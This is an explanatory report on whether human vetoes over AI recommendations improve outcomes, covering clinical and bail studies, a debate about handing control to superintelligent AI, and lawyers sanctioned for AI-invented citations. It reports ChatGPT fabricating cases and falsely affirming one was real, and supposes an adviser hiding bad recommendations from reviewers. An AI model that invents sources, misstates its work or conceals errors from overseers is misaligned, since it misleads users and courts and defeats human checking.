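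People can start accepting less of an AI's advice even without a bad experience with it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants made a series of personal finance decisions with advice that was always sound. Nobody told them whether they or the AI had been right. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable still accepted less of the advice as the session went on. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this decline to the burden on participants of repeatedly weighing the AI's view against their own.

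They also tested an AI that openly gave advice on only some of the decisions. These self-described experts accepted more of its advice than of the advice from an AI that always gave it, while people with little confidence in their own knowledge tended to accept less. Giving advice less often might therefore reduce one group's error and increase the other's.

The desire to save effort can lead people either to accept a recommendation or to reject it. People with no answer of their own find it easiest to accept the recommendation, while those who already have an answer find it easier to keep it than to work out why the AI disagrees. This would explain why the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the beginners did, and why experts also reject more good advice.

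*Trusting the Tool* reports that people over-rely on AI less when they are asked to decide before seeing its recommendation. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, and helped little when they saw them afterwards. A hospital that makes its doctors commit to a diagnosis first may protect them from bad advice but also make good advice less useful.

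Which error is more common also depends on how often the AI is right. Participants in the used-car experiment accepted about 61% of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 28% of the correct ones, which makes them look too trusting. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so they had many more chances to reject good advice. As a result, they rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and accepted wrong advice in about 15.3%, and by that count they were too sceptical.

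If people kept those habits with an AI that was right half the time, they would accept bad advice in about 31% of all decisions and reject good advice in 14%. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would accept bad advice in 3% and reject good advice in 26%. Their habits would probably change as they got used to a better system, and the Dratsch experiment suggests that they might then catch fewer of its remaining mistakes.

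## Whether a human veto makes outcomes better

Participants in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues could reject the AI's advice. The AI was right 75% of the time, but the participants were right in only about 64% of their decisions, because they rejected more correct advice than incorrect advice. A human veto improves accuracy only if it prevents more mistakes than it adds.

### The veto condition

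Let p be the share of recommendations that are right, c the share of wrong ones that the human catches and corrects, and f the share of right ones that the human wrongly replaces. If people carried out every recommendation, their accuracy would be p. With a veto, it is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c.

The first part is the good advice that survives the review, and the second is the bad advice that the human puts right. Subtracting p gives the change in accuracy, (1 − p)c − pf, so the veto helps only if

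(1 − p)c > pf.

Suppose a doctor corrects 30% of the wrong recommendations she sees and spoils 5% of the right ones.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 50 |
| Mistakes the doctor corrects | 60 | 15 |
| Good recommendations she spoils | 40 | 47.5 |
| Accuracy with her veto | 82% | about 92% |

The doctor is equally skilled in both columns, but the better AI makes fewer mistakes for her to catch and gives more good advice that she might wrongly reject. Her veto stops helping once p exceeds c/(c + f), which is about 86% here.

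Equivalently, c/f must be greater than p/(1 − p). If the AI is right 80% of the time, the doctor must be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong recommendation as to spoil a right one. At 95% she must be more than 19 times as likely, and at 99% more than 99 times. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, a doctor who spoiled 5% of the right recommendations would lower accuracy even if she corrected every wrong one.

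The formula compares the veto with an AI acting alone. If the doctor is right 70% of the time without help, the second AI raises her accuracy to 92%, but that AI would be right 95% of the time without her. AI can therefore help a clinic's doctors even when their veto makes the AI's results worse.

### Seven clinical datasets

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives a closely related rule for yes-or-no questions. The rule assumes that the AI is more accurate than the human, and that the human never changes an initial answer that matches the AI's. The human's final decisions are then more accurate than the AI's only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the human overrules it.

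They examined seven datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Their published counts give p, c and f for each one:

| Task | AI alone (p) | AI's mistakes corrected (c) | AI's right answers replaced (f) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 80% | 66% | 20% | 77% |
| Heart rhythms on ECG | 70% | 29% | 17% | 66% |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 78% | 86% | 11% | 88% |
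| Bleeding risk in the gut | 83% | 49% | 16% | 78% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 81% | 39% | 10% | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 80% | 63% | 10% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions | 73% | 42% | 5% | 80% |

The clinicians did better than the AI in three datasets and worse in four. The radiologists reading knee scans corrected two-thirds of the AI's mistakes, but they also replaced one in five of its right answers, so they ended up less accurate than the AI. The endoscopists examining colorectal lesions corrected only 42% of its mistakes but ended up more accurate than the AI. Counting only corrected mistakes would make the radiologists look like the better reviewers.

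In all four failures, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians' first answers. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's tendency to correct it, but their counts suggest that the radiologists lost accuracy mainly by trusting themselves too much. The radiologists kept their own answer in 202 of the 223 cases where they were right about a knee and the AI was wrong, but also in 238 of the 284 cases where they were wrong and the AI was right.

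Five of the seven datasets used a simulated AI. The clinicians improved on the AI in both datasets that used a real one, but two are too few to show that using a real AI makes a difference.

### Experiments on human-AI teams

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) points to the same conclusion with much more evidence. It combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, comparing each human-AI team with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better. It reports the differences in Hedges' g, which expresses a gap in standard deviations so that researchers can compare results from different tasks.

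On average, the teams did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) highlights how much this depended on relative skill. Teams gained 0.46 over humans alone when the humans were better than the AI, but adding a human when the AI was better produced a loss of 0.54. The veto condition predicts this pattern, because a more accurate AI leaves less for a human to correct.

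Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. That could have meant people were learning to work with AI, or that the newer systems were easier to work with.

The follow-up, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, makes this less likely. It included only experiments with generative AI, and its 420 papers hardly overlap with the earlier set. Human-AI teams again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20.

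AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage and describe this as a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability.

Neither analysis isolates the veto, since people can work with an AI in many other ways. In the 2026 data, teams that divided a task into parts tended to do better than those that did not. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) also reports a clear exception to the average, in which people working with GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. People answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own, and GPT-4o raised their performance by an average of 24 percentage points. People improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve by itself. The veto formula leaves out this kind of benefit because it treats the recommendation as fixed, whereas a person who works through a problem with an AI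 may reach an answer that neither had at the start.

### Judges who override risk scores

Bail decisions provide evidence from real overrides. Many American judges receive a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit a new crime before trial, along with a recommendation they can reject. It is hard to tell whether they reject it wisely, because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

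Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around it in a large mid-Atlantic city where defendants came before judges almost at random. Their method has three steps:

1. They take a judge's release rate, for example 70%, and imagine an algorithm that also releases 70% of defendants, starting with those with the lowest risk scores. Without this step, a strict judge would look skilled simply because fewer defendants were free to commit crimes.
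2. They estimate how the algorithm's 70% would have behaved. This judge detained some of them, but other judges released similar people. By comparing strict and lenient judges, the researchers project what would have happened if everyone with a low enough score had gone free.
3. They compare that estimate with the behaviour of the people the judge actually released.

The judges' overrides of the algorithm raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

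An employer could not have found those skilled judges by counting overrides, because both groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar records. The groups also had similar amounts of experience, though the skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

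A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to have found the opposite. Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues (2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*) randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw a risk score and its recommendation. The judge then either demanded cash bail or released the person without a deposit.

Randomisation solves part of the selective labels problem. The cases with the score and the cases without it should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released without a deposit. If the judge releases more of these people after seeing the score, the judge must be wrongly demanding bail from fewer of them. So the researchers can measure the change in the judge's error rate without knowing the error rate itself.

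In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in about 75% of cases with the score and 70% without it, but the score did not make them more accurate. The judge's veto did help, since following every recommendation would have made the decisions less accurate at identifying who would miss court or commit a violent crime. This was largely because the system recommended bail for too many people who would have done neither.

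Both findings can be true, even setting aside the differences between the two places. A score can rank defendants well but come with a recommendation that is too strict. The Wisconsin study tested the recommendation as issued, so the judge got credit for being more lenient. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so their judges got credit only for choosing the right people to release. A court could respond to both results by letting judges or legislators set how strict the system is, while limiting overrides in individual cases.

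Whether a human veto improves outcomes may matter less in some courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on AI in judicial decisions and concluded that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Clinicians and business owners

Medical trials usually test whether AI improves doctors' decisions, and less often whether doctors improve the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both with 70 American physicians, written cases and a version of GPT-4 that compared its own analysis with the doctor's. Physicians using conventional resources scored 75%, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answer first scored 82%. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group that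 used the AI, so the trial doesn't show that the physicians' final say made the results better or worse.

Among physicians who answered before consulting the AI, consulting it raised the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. Unlike the physicians in the Lahore trials, they saw only mistakes the AI made on its own.

The trial also showed that an AI asked for a second opinion can repeat the physician's own diagnoses, which gives the physician no reason to reconsider a mistake. In a sample of cases where the physicians had entered their answers first, all three of their diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first.

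*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. The software reviewed clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them about possible mistakes, but they could ignore the warnings. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of patients who said they felt better afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups. The study had no group treated by AI alone, so it does not show whether the clinicians' veto improved outcomes.

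An experiment with small businesses in Kenya shows how much the results of AI advice can depend on who receives it. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 640 entrepreneurs to receive either a GPT-4 business mentor on WhatsApp or a standard business guide. The mentor had no effect on average, but entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well did roughly 15% to 20% better with it, while those with weaker businesses did roughly 8% to 10% worse (the estimates differ between versions of the paper).

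The stronger entrepreneurs may have been better at rejecting bad advice, but they may also have asked easier questions or carried out the same advice more competently. The veto formula covers only the first explanation. The same price cut could help a shop that can buy stock cheaply and ruin one that can't.

### The case for removing the veto

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in JAMA in August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care in cognitive tasks such as diagnosis than doctors with or without AI. Medical Economics reports that they predict autonomous AI could be ready for some, and maybe many, clinical workflows by 2030. One co-author, Vinod Khosla, has invested in OpenAI and the health company Curai Health, and another, Neal Khosla, runs Curai Health.

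The full argument against a human veto needs five premises:

1. AI will become more accurate than the people who review its recommendations.
2. The tests of accuracy measure what the user wants.
3. Reviewers will not become selective enough to keep up.
4. Fewer mistakes mean less harm.
5. Whoever produces the best outcomes should decide.

Emanuel and colleagues argue directly for the first and third. The conclusion that people should lose their veto also depends on the other three.

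**AI will become more accurate.** There is already substantial evidence for this. In one study the essay cites, OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of 302 of those cases. In a trial, diabetes patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

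However, most of the studies used simulated cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) cautions that such results do not establish safety or effectiveness in real care. In a written case, someone has already collected the relevant facts. A doctor with a real patient may notice that the patient is struggling to breathe or know that the patient can't afford the recommended drug. The psychologist Paul Meehl called these "broken leg" cases, after a man whose weekly trip to the cinema is easy to predict until he breaks his leg.

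Private information justifies a veto only if people use it well, and most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic study did not. Instead of vetoing a recommendation, a clinic could give the AI the missing fact and ask again. This works when the doctor knows that the fact matters, but in the Oxford experiment, people who left important symptoms out of their messages to chatbots often did not know that those symptoms mattered.

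**The tests measure what the user wants.** An insurer's software might accurately predict which treatments the insurer can refuse to pay for. Its recommendations could be right 95% of the time by the insurer's standard but only 70% by the patient's. If the doctor in the worked example applied the patient's standard, her veto would still help, because 70% is below her limit of 86%. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a more capable adviser does not necessarily share more of the user's preferences.

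This is a strong reason to keep a veto, as long as its holder is on the user's side. Cigna's medical directors worked for the insurer, so their power to refuse a denial gave patients limited protection against the insurer's interests. A capable adviser with different aims might also make its bad recommendations hard to spot, which would lower c in the cases where the veto mattered most.

**Reviewers will not keep up.** The essay points out that experts tend to distrust algorithms and that endoscopists lost skill after becoming used to AI-assisted colonoscopy. It also cites the 2024 meta-analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies. The review found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone, which doesn't show that the physicians did harm.

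Reviewers could respond by overriding less often. Suppose the doctor intervenes only when she knows a specific fact that the AI doesn't. She might catch only 15% of its mistakes but wrongly override 0.5% of its good advice. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, she would then correct 7.5 mistakes per 1,000 recommendations and introduce 4.75 new ones. Her veto would improve outcomes until the AI was right about 97% of the time, instead of 86%.

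Chess is a common example of people no longer being useful partners to AI. According to Medical Economics, AI alone had surpassed the best human-AI teams by 2017. But everything that matters in chess is on the board, so the player has no information that the AI lacks. Doctors and judges deciding bail are more likely to know something relevant that the AI doesn't.

A veto can lower accuracy and still reduce harm if the mistakes it prevents are sufficiently worse than those it adds. With the AI that is right 95% of the time, the original doctor corrects 15 mistakes and adds 47.5. She reduces total harm if the average mistake she corrects is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as the average one she adds. Afroogh and colleagues similarly argue for keeping humans involved in high-risk tasks because humans may reduce rare errors with serious consequences.

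Some severe mistakes are hard to catch. A doctor will probably notice a dose that is ten times too high, but she may miss a rare cancer that the AI also missed. Her own overrides can also be fatal. A hospital that wants to defend its doctors' veto as a way to catch severe mistakes needs to record how serious the mistakes they corrected and introduced were, because accuracy figures count all mistakes equally.

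The right to make a decision doesn't always depend on who would produce the best outcome. A patient may refuse an operation even if the surgeon is right to recommend it. He has this right because it is his body, whether or not such refusals improve average survival. This argument gives the veto to the patient, not his doctor, so if he prefers the AI's plan, he could reasonably ask the doctor not to interfere.

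A patient may equally want a human to decide. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that physicians have to be in the loop, and doubted that people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). Afroogh and colleagues also note that patients often value the human touch and emotional support of nurses and doctors, even where an AI could match or exceed their diagnostic accuracy. If the veto exists for this reason, its defenders need not claim that it makes diagnoses more accurate, but they should tell patients about its drawbacks.

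### Handing decisions to superintelligent AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about a much larger version of this question, whether humanity should keep control over superintelligent systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on 25 November that a consensus had developed among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to such systems instead of fighting to keep control. The report relied on people familiar with internal discussions.

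Mills describes the argument that when AI has proved better than people at tasks such as curing diseases and preventing disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, for people to insist on keeping control. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less, or not at all.

Mills linked this view to past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei said that people would want to hand life-critical and safety-critical cases to AI. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its AI, Claude, not to undermine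 human oversight.

The critics' main objection was that giving up some decisions could gradually lead to giving up free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. His colleague Dean Ball calls the expectation that AI will take over a "silent consensus". In a Harvard lecture, Ball said that people in the industry expect this because it seems inevitable to them, not because they agree it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

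Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted humans to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He said Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that people should not trade away their self-determination for efficiency or security. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions would not justify giving up self-government.

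His view of automating tasks was more mixed. He said that more automation could save lives in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He also said that companies might need to slow or stop some deployments to limit job losses, and that humans should supervise AI systems that help build their successors. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report.

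Amodei and Altman agreed more than the dispute suggested. Altman had called gradually handing society's future to AI a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the same words about handing governance to AI, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

Some observers doubted that these statements settled the matter. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that it was reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, considered the Axios framing uncharitable and found Amodei's reply consistent with his earlier public statements. But Mowshowitz also argued that no AI company has a workable plan for keeping control of superintelligent AI, and that every alternative except not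 building it is at least as bad.

The comparison with self-driving cars works best where people agree on what counts as a mistake. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, and researchers can count them with and without a human driver. But people disagree about how a society should distribute its resources, so nobody can calculate p until someone decides whose aims count, and an AI's accuracy can't justify letting it make that decision.

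Amodei's distinction between tasks and governance fits this difference, but many decisions involve both. For example, choosing which patient gets the last intensive-care bed requires predicting who will survive and judging whether survival is all that matters. A hospital could let an AI make the prediction without a human veto and still leave the judgement to people.

Keeping humans formally in charge would not fully answer the critics either. Newsweek also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. A parliament that no longer understood finance could still vote on every budget an AI proposed, but it would not effectively control the decision.

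## The duty to check a recommendation before acting on it

People who keep the last step may have to answer for how they take it. When a physician follows a radiologist's reading, or a lawyer relies on a forensic accountant, American law expects them to test the advice before acting on it. Yao calls this the duty to cross-examine and would extend it to advice from AI. A professional under this duty must:

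- use independent judgment;
- reject advice that is obviously wrong;
- ask for clarification when the advice is unclear or falls outside the adviser's competence.

A professional who follows a clearly unreasonable recommendation without checking it may be comparatively negligent, meaning they bear a share of the loss proportional to their fault.

Yao limits the duty to cases where the professional has access to what they need to check the recommendation. If a consultant hides an important assumption or presents a guess as a fact, liability shifts back towards the consultant. Yao compares this to prescription drugs, where a manufacturer that adequately warns the prescribing doctor may not also have to warn the patient, because the doctor is there to weigh the risks. Similarly, an AI system that gives a lawyer enough information about its sources and uncertainty would leave her responsible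 for verifying its answers.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Judge P. Kevin Castel, in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), set out what Mata's lawyers did next:

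1. **Research.** Steven Schwartz, who had always practised in state courts, found that his firm's research service had limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he took for "a super search engine". He asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and then to provide cases in support. It made them up.
2. **Filing, 1 March.** Schwartz could not practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca checked its flow and grammar but read none of the cases.
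3. **Warning, 15 March.** Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca passed their reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither of them withdrew the brief.
4. **Continued defence, April.** Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. Schwartz put together excerpts from ChatGPT, and LoDuca swore to an affidavit that he had no part in preparing. LoDuca had also gained extra time by telling the court that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away.
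5. **Admission, 25 May.** After Castel threatened sanctions, Schwartz admitted that the cases were bogus and had come from ChatGPT.

Schwartz attached screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases, *Varghese*, was real. It answered that the case existed and was available on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. His first affidavit suggested that he had asked before relying on the case in court. Twelve days later, he swore that he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was fake. If the second account is true, the question was not a precaution. Even if the first is true, it was a poor check, because he asked the same system that had given him the case.

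He had a better way to check. He knew of free websites where anyone can look up a decision by its citation, and when he looked for *Varghese* he could not find it. He told the court he had thought the decision might be unpublished or hard to access.

This evidence also shows a weakness in how Yao states the limit on the duty. Yao writes that a professional cannot cross-examine an AI-generated authority if the interface conceals its uncertainty, sources or limits. But Avianca's lawyers discovered the problem by searching for the cases, without ever seeing the conversation with ChatGPT. The limit should therefore depend on whether the professional had any reliable way to check, including ways that don't involve the AI.

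Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also ordered the lawyers to write to Mata and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. But under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a document to the court certifies, after an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a proper basis. This obligation continues after filing, so a lawyer who learns that a case is fake cannot keep relying on it.

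Because Castel had raised sanctions without a request from Avianca, he could impose them only if he found bad faith, not just poor research. He found that LoDuca had acted in bad faith by making no inquiry, giving a sworn statement about documents he knew nothing about, and lying about the vacation. Schwartz had strong reason to think *Varghese* did not exist and avoided confirming it. He also claimed ChatGPT had "supplemented" his research when it had supplied all his substantive arguments.

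Castel wrote that the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca questioned the cases. *Mata* is an imperfect example of a penalty for failing to check, because much of what Castel punished was the lawyers' dishonesty after others had checked the cases.

### Sanctions since 2023

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of similar cases. It covers decisions where a court found or implied that a party had relied on false material from generative AI, usually invented citations, and some where the court discussed alleged AI use without confirming it. The database held 2,334 cases in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The database cannot show how often people file invented cases, because it leaves out those that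 nobody noticed. Charlotin also finds American decisions more easily because American court records are more accessible.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In the United States, about 60% of cases involved people representing themselves and 40% involved lawyers in June, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

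Federal appeals courts have joined the trial courts in imposing penalties. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit sanctioned two lawyers in March 2026 for fake citations and misrepresentations in their appeal briefs. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction*, an analysis by a legal data company, describes two more cases. The Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and said it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit suspended a lawyer from practising before it for six months and said the discipline was severe because the lawyer had repeatedly lacked candour.

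The largest American financial penalty in the database, as of October, came from a family dispute over a winery in Oregon. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the plaintiffs' three briefs cited 15 cases that did not exist and attributed eight invented quotations to real authorities. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke set a fine of $15,500 using the Oregon Court of Appeals' price list, which charges $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation. He reasoned that a fixed price might not deter anyone because "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living." He also made two lawyers pay $94,704.38 of their opponents' legal fees, which brought the total to $110,204.38.

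Clarke also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims permanently. After the other side identified the first fake cases, the lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, filed another brief with six more. His amended briefs deleted the false citations but kept the statements of law those citations had supposedly supported. Clarke called this an attempted cover-up. He thought the client had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself, and Brigandi has since said he never used AI. The plaintiffs appealed later rulings in the case in July 2026.

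On 24 November 2026, the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four invented cases. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes how a federal judge let her either produce the cases or explain why she could not. She submitted 1,395 pages of other decisions. At a hearing she offered three cases with similar names or different dates, and admitted using AI only when the judge asked. The federal court fined her $7,500. The suspension also rested on misconduct towards other clients, including a couple who had won a $625,000 malpractice judgment against her, so it does not show what penalty the fake citations alone would have brought.

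The duty applies no matter who or what made the mistake. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes *State v. Smith*, in which the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious cases in a criminal appeal brief. The lawyer denied that generative AI had written that part, and the court did not determine where the cases came from. The court still referred her to its disciplinary counsel in December 2026, because lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI.

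### When someone else wrote the filing

In Type 2 planning, the person who acts usually did not write the plan, just as a lawyer who signs a brief often did not draft it. Law & Crime reports that the Oregon Court of Appeals considers it irrelevant whether a colleague or a computer wrote the first draft. The lawyer who signs the final version certifies that its citations are not "contrived from thin air".

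Cases about local counsel test the limits of this duty. An out-of-state lawyer often needs a local lawyer's support to appear in a federal court, and the local lawyer may do little of the work.

| Lawyer | Part in the filing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LoDuca in *Mata* | Signed it without reading the cases | Shared a $5,000 penalty with Schwartz and the firm |
| Two lawyers in *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025) | Signed a colleague's draft | $1,000 each; the drafter paid $3,000 |
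| Timothy Murphy, local counsel in *Couvrette* | Did not sign the briefs, and looked briefly at one after its filing | $14,205.66, or 15% of the opponents' fees |
| Local counsel in a Delaware federal case (2026) | Said that he received the brief at the last minute | Found in violation, but not fined |

Murphy's case shows that the duty to check does not depend on a signature. Oregon Catalyst's *More AI Hallucinations in an Oregon Court* quotes his defence that he took no part in the briefing and did not know the local rules required him to review it. But the rules require local counsel to "meaningfully participate" in a case. Clarke had warned the lawyers about breaking local rules and encouraged local counsel to help prevent it. A month later, Murphy emailed that Brigandi would handle everything for the first brief. Clarke held that Murphy's decision to exercise no oversight was a wilful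 violation.

Clarke added that meaningful participation does not ordinarily require local counsel to confirm every citation. Murphy therefore owed less than the full duty to check, and he had not met even that lesser duty. The same distinction would suit a hospital or company that uses AI, where a manager cannot repeat every check her staff make but can find out whether they make any.

In November 2026, a Delaware judge found that all three lawyers on a brief with AI-invented authorities had broken the rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, the local counsel, had said he received the brief late but had taken responsibility for its errors.

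The two rulings are compatible if a lawyer can be answerable without deserving a penalty. The Delaware lawyer was answerable for the brief, but he had little time to check it and did not blame anyone else. Murphy had months, and he argued that the briefs were not his concern. Time matters because it is one of the conditions for effective control, but a lack of it should not excuse too much. A lawyer who receives a brief an hour before the deadline can ask for an extension or refuse to support the brief. If late delivery were a reliable excuse, local counsel would also have a reason to prefer it.

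Signing is therefore enough to make a lawyer answerable, but the penalty depends on what the lawyer knew, could have done, and did after someone found the mistake.

### What a check involves

The same legal brief can contain errors that take very different amounts of work to find. Hicks, who writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes court records, separates four kinds:

| Error | What would catch it |
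|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A free citation lookup |
| The case exists but does not support the point | A careful reading of the case |
| A later court has overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks how later decisions treat a case, usually by subscription |
| The argument gives away something the client needed | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Only the first check takes a minute or two and no legal skill, and even that check can fail. Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order as an example, and according to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both imported its full text, with links to the citations inside it. Both services removed the text within days.

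People skip easy checks outside the law too. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were to works that do not exist. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

Diagnoses and strategies are more like the last row of the table. No database lists the correct diagnosis for a particular patient. A doctor can check that a drug exists and that the dose is within the normal range, but confirming the diagnosis may mean redoing most of the diagnostic work. A manager with an AI's five-year business strategy can quickly verify its sales figures but not yet its forecast. She can examine whether its assumptions are reasonable, but this requires much of the knowledge needed to write a strategy herself.

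A duty to check must therefore mean different things for different recommendations. Checking a citation can mean confirming that it is correct, but checking a diagnosis or strategy more often means looking for particular faults, such as a missing symptom, a dangerous alternative or an assumption the user knows is false.

### Doctors and the standard of care

Under medical negligence law in the United States and many other countries, a doctor is negligent if her care falls below what a reasonably competent doctor in her field would have provided in the circumstances, and she is liable if that failure harms the patient. This test does not directly address whether she checked an AI's advice. Expert witnesses usually tell the court what competent doctors would have done.

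Suppose accepted practice for a certain head injury is to scan the patient before sending him home, and an undetected bleed or the scan itself later harms him.

| | The doctor follows the AI | The doctor departs from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI recommends a scan** | She gave accepted care, so she is probably not negligent, even if the scan caused harm | She sent him home without a scan, so she is probably negligent unless she had a good reason |
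| **The AI recommends no scan** | She departed from accepted care, and the AI's advice does not excuse her by itself | She gave accepted care, so she is probably not negligent, even if the AI was right |

In each case the result depends mainly on how the doctor's care compares with accepted practice, not on whether she agreed with the AI. The recommendation can still matter as evidence. If she dismissed a correct warning, she will find it hard to argue that nobody could have known about the danger, but she is in a better position if she recorded why she disagreed.

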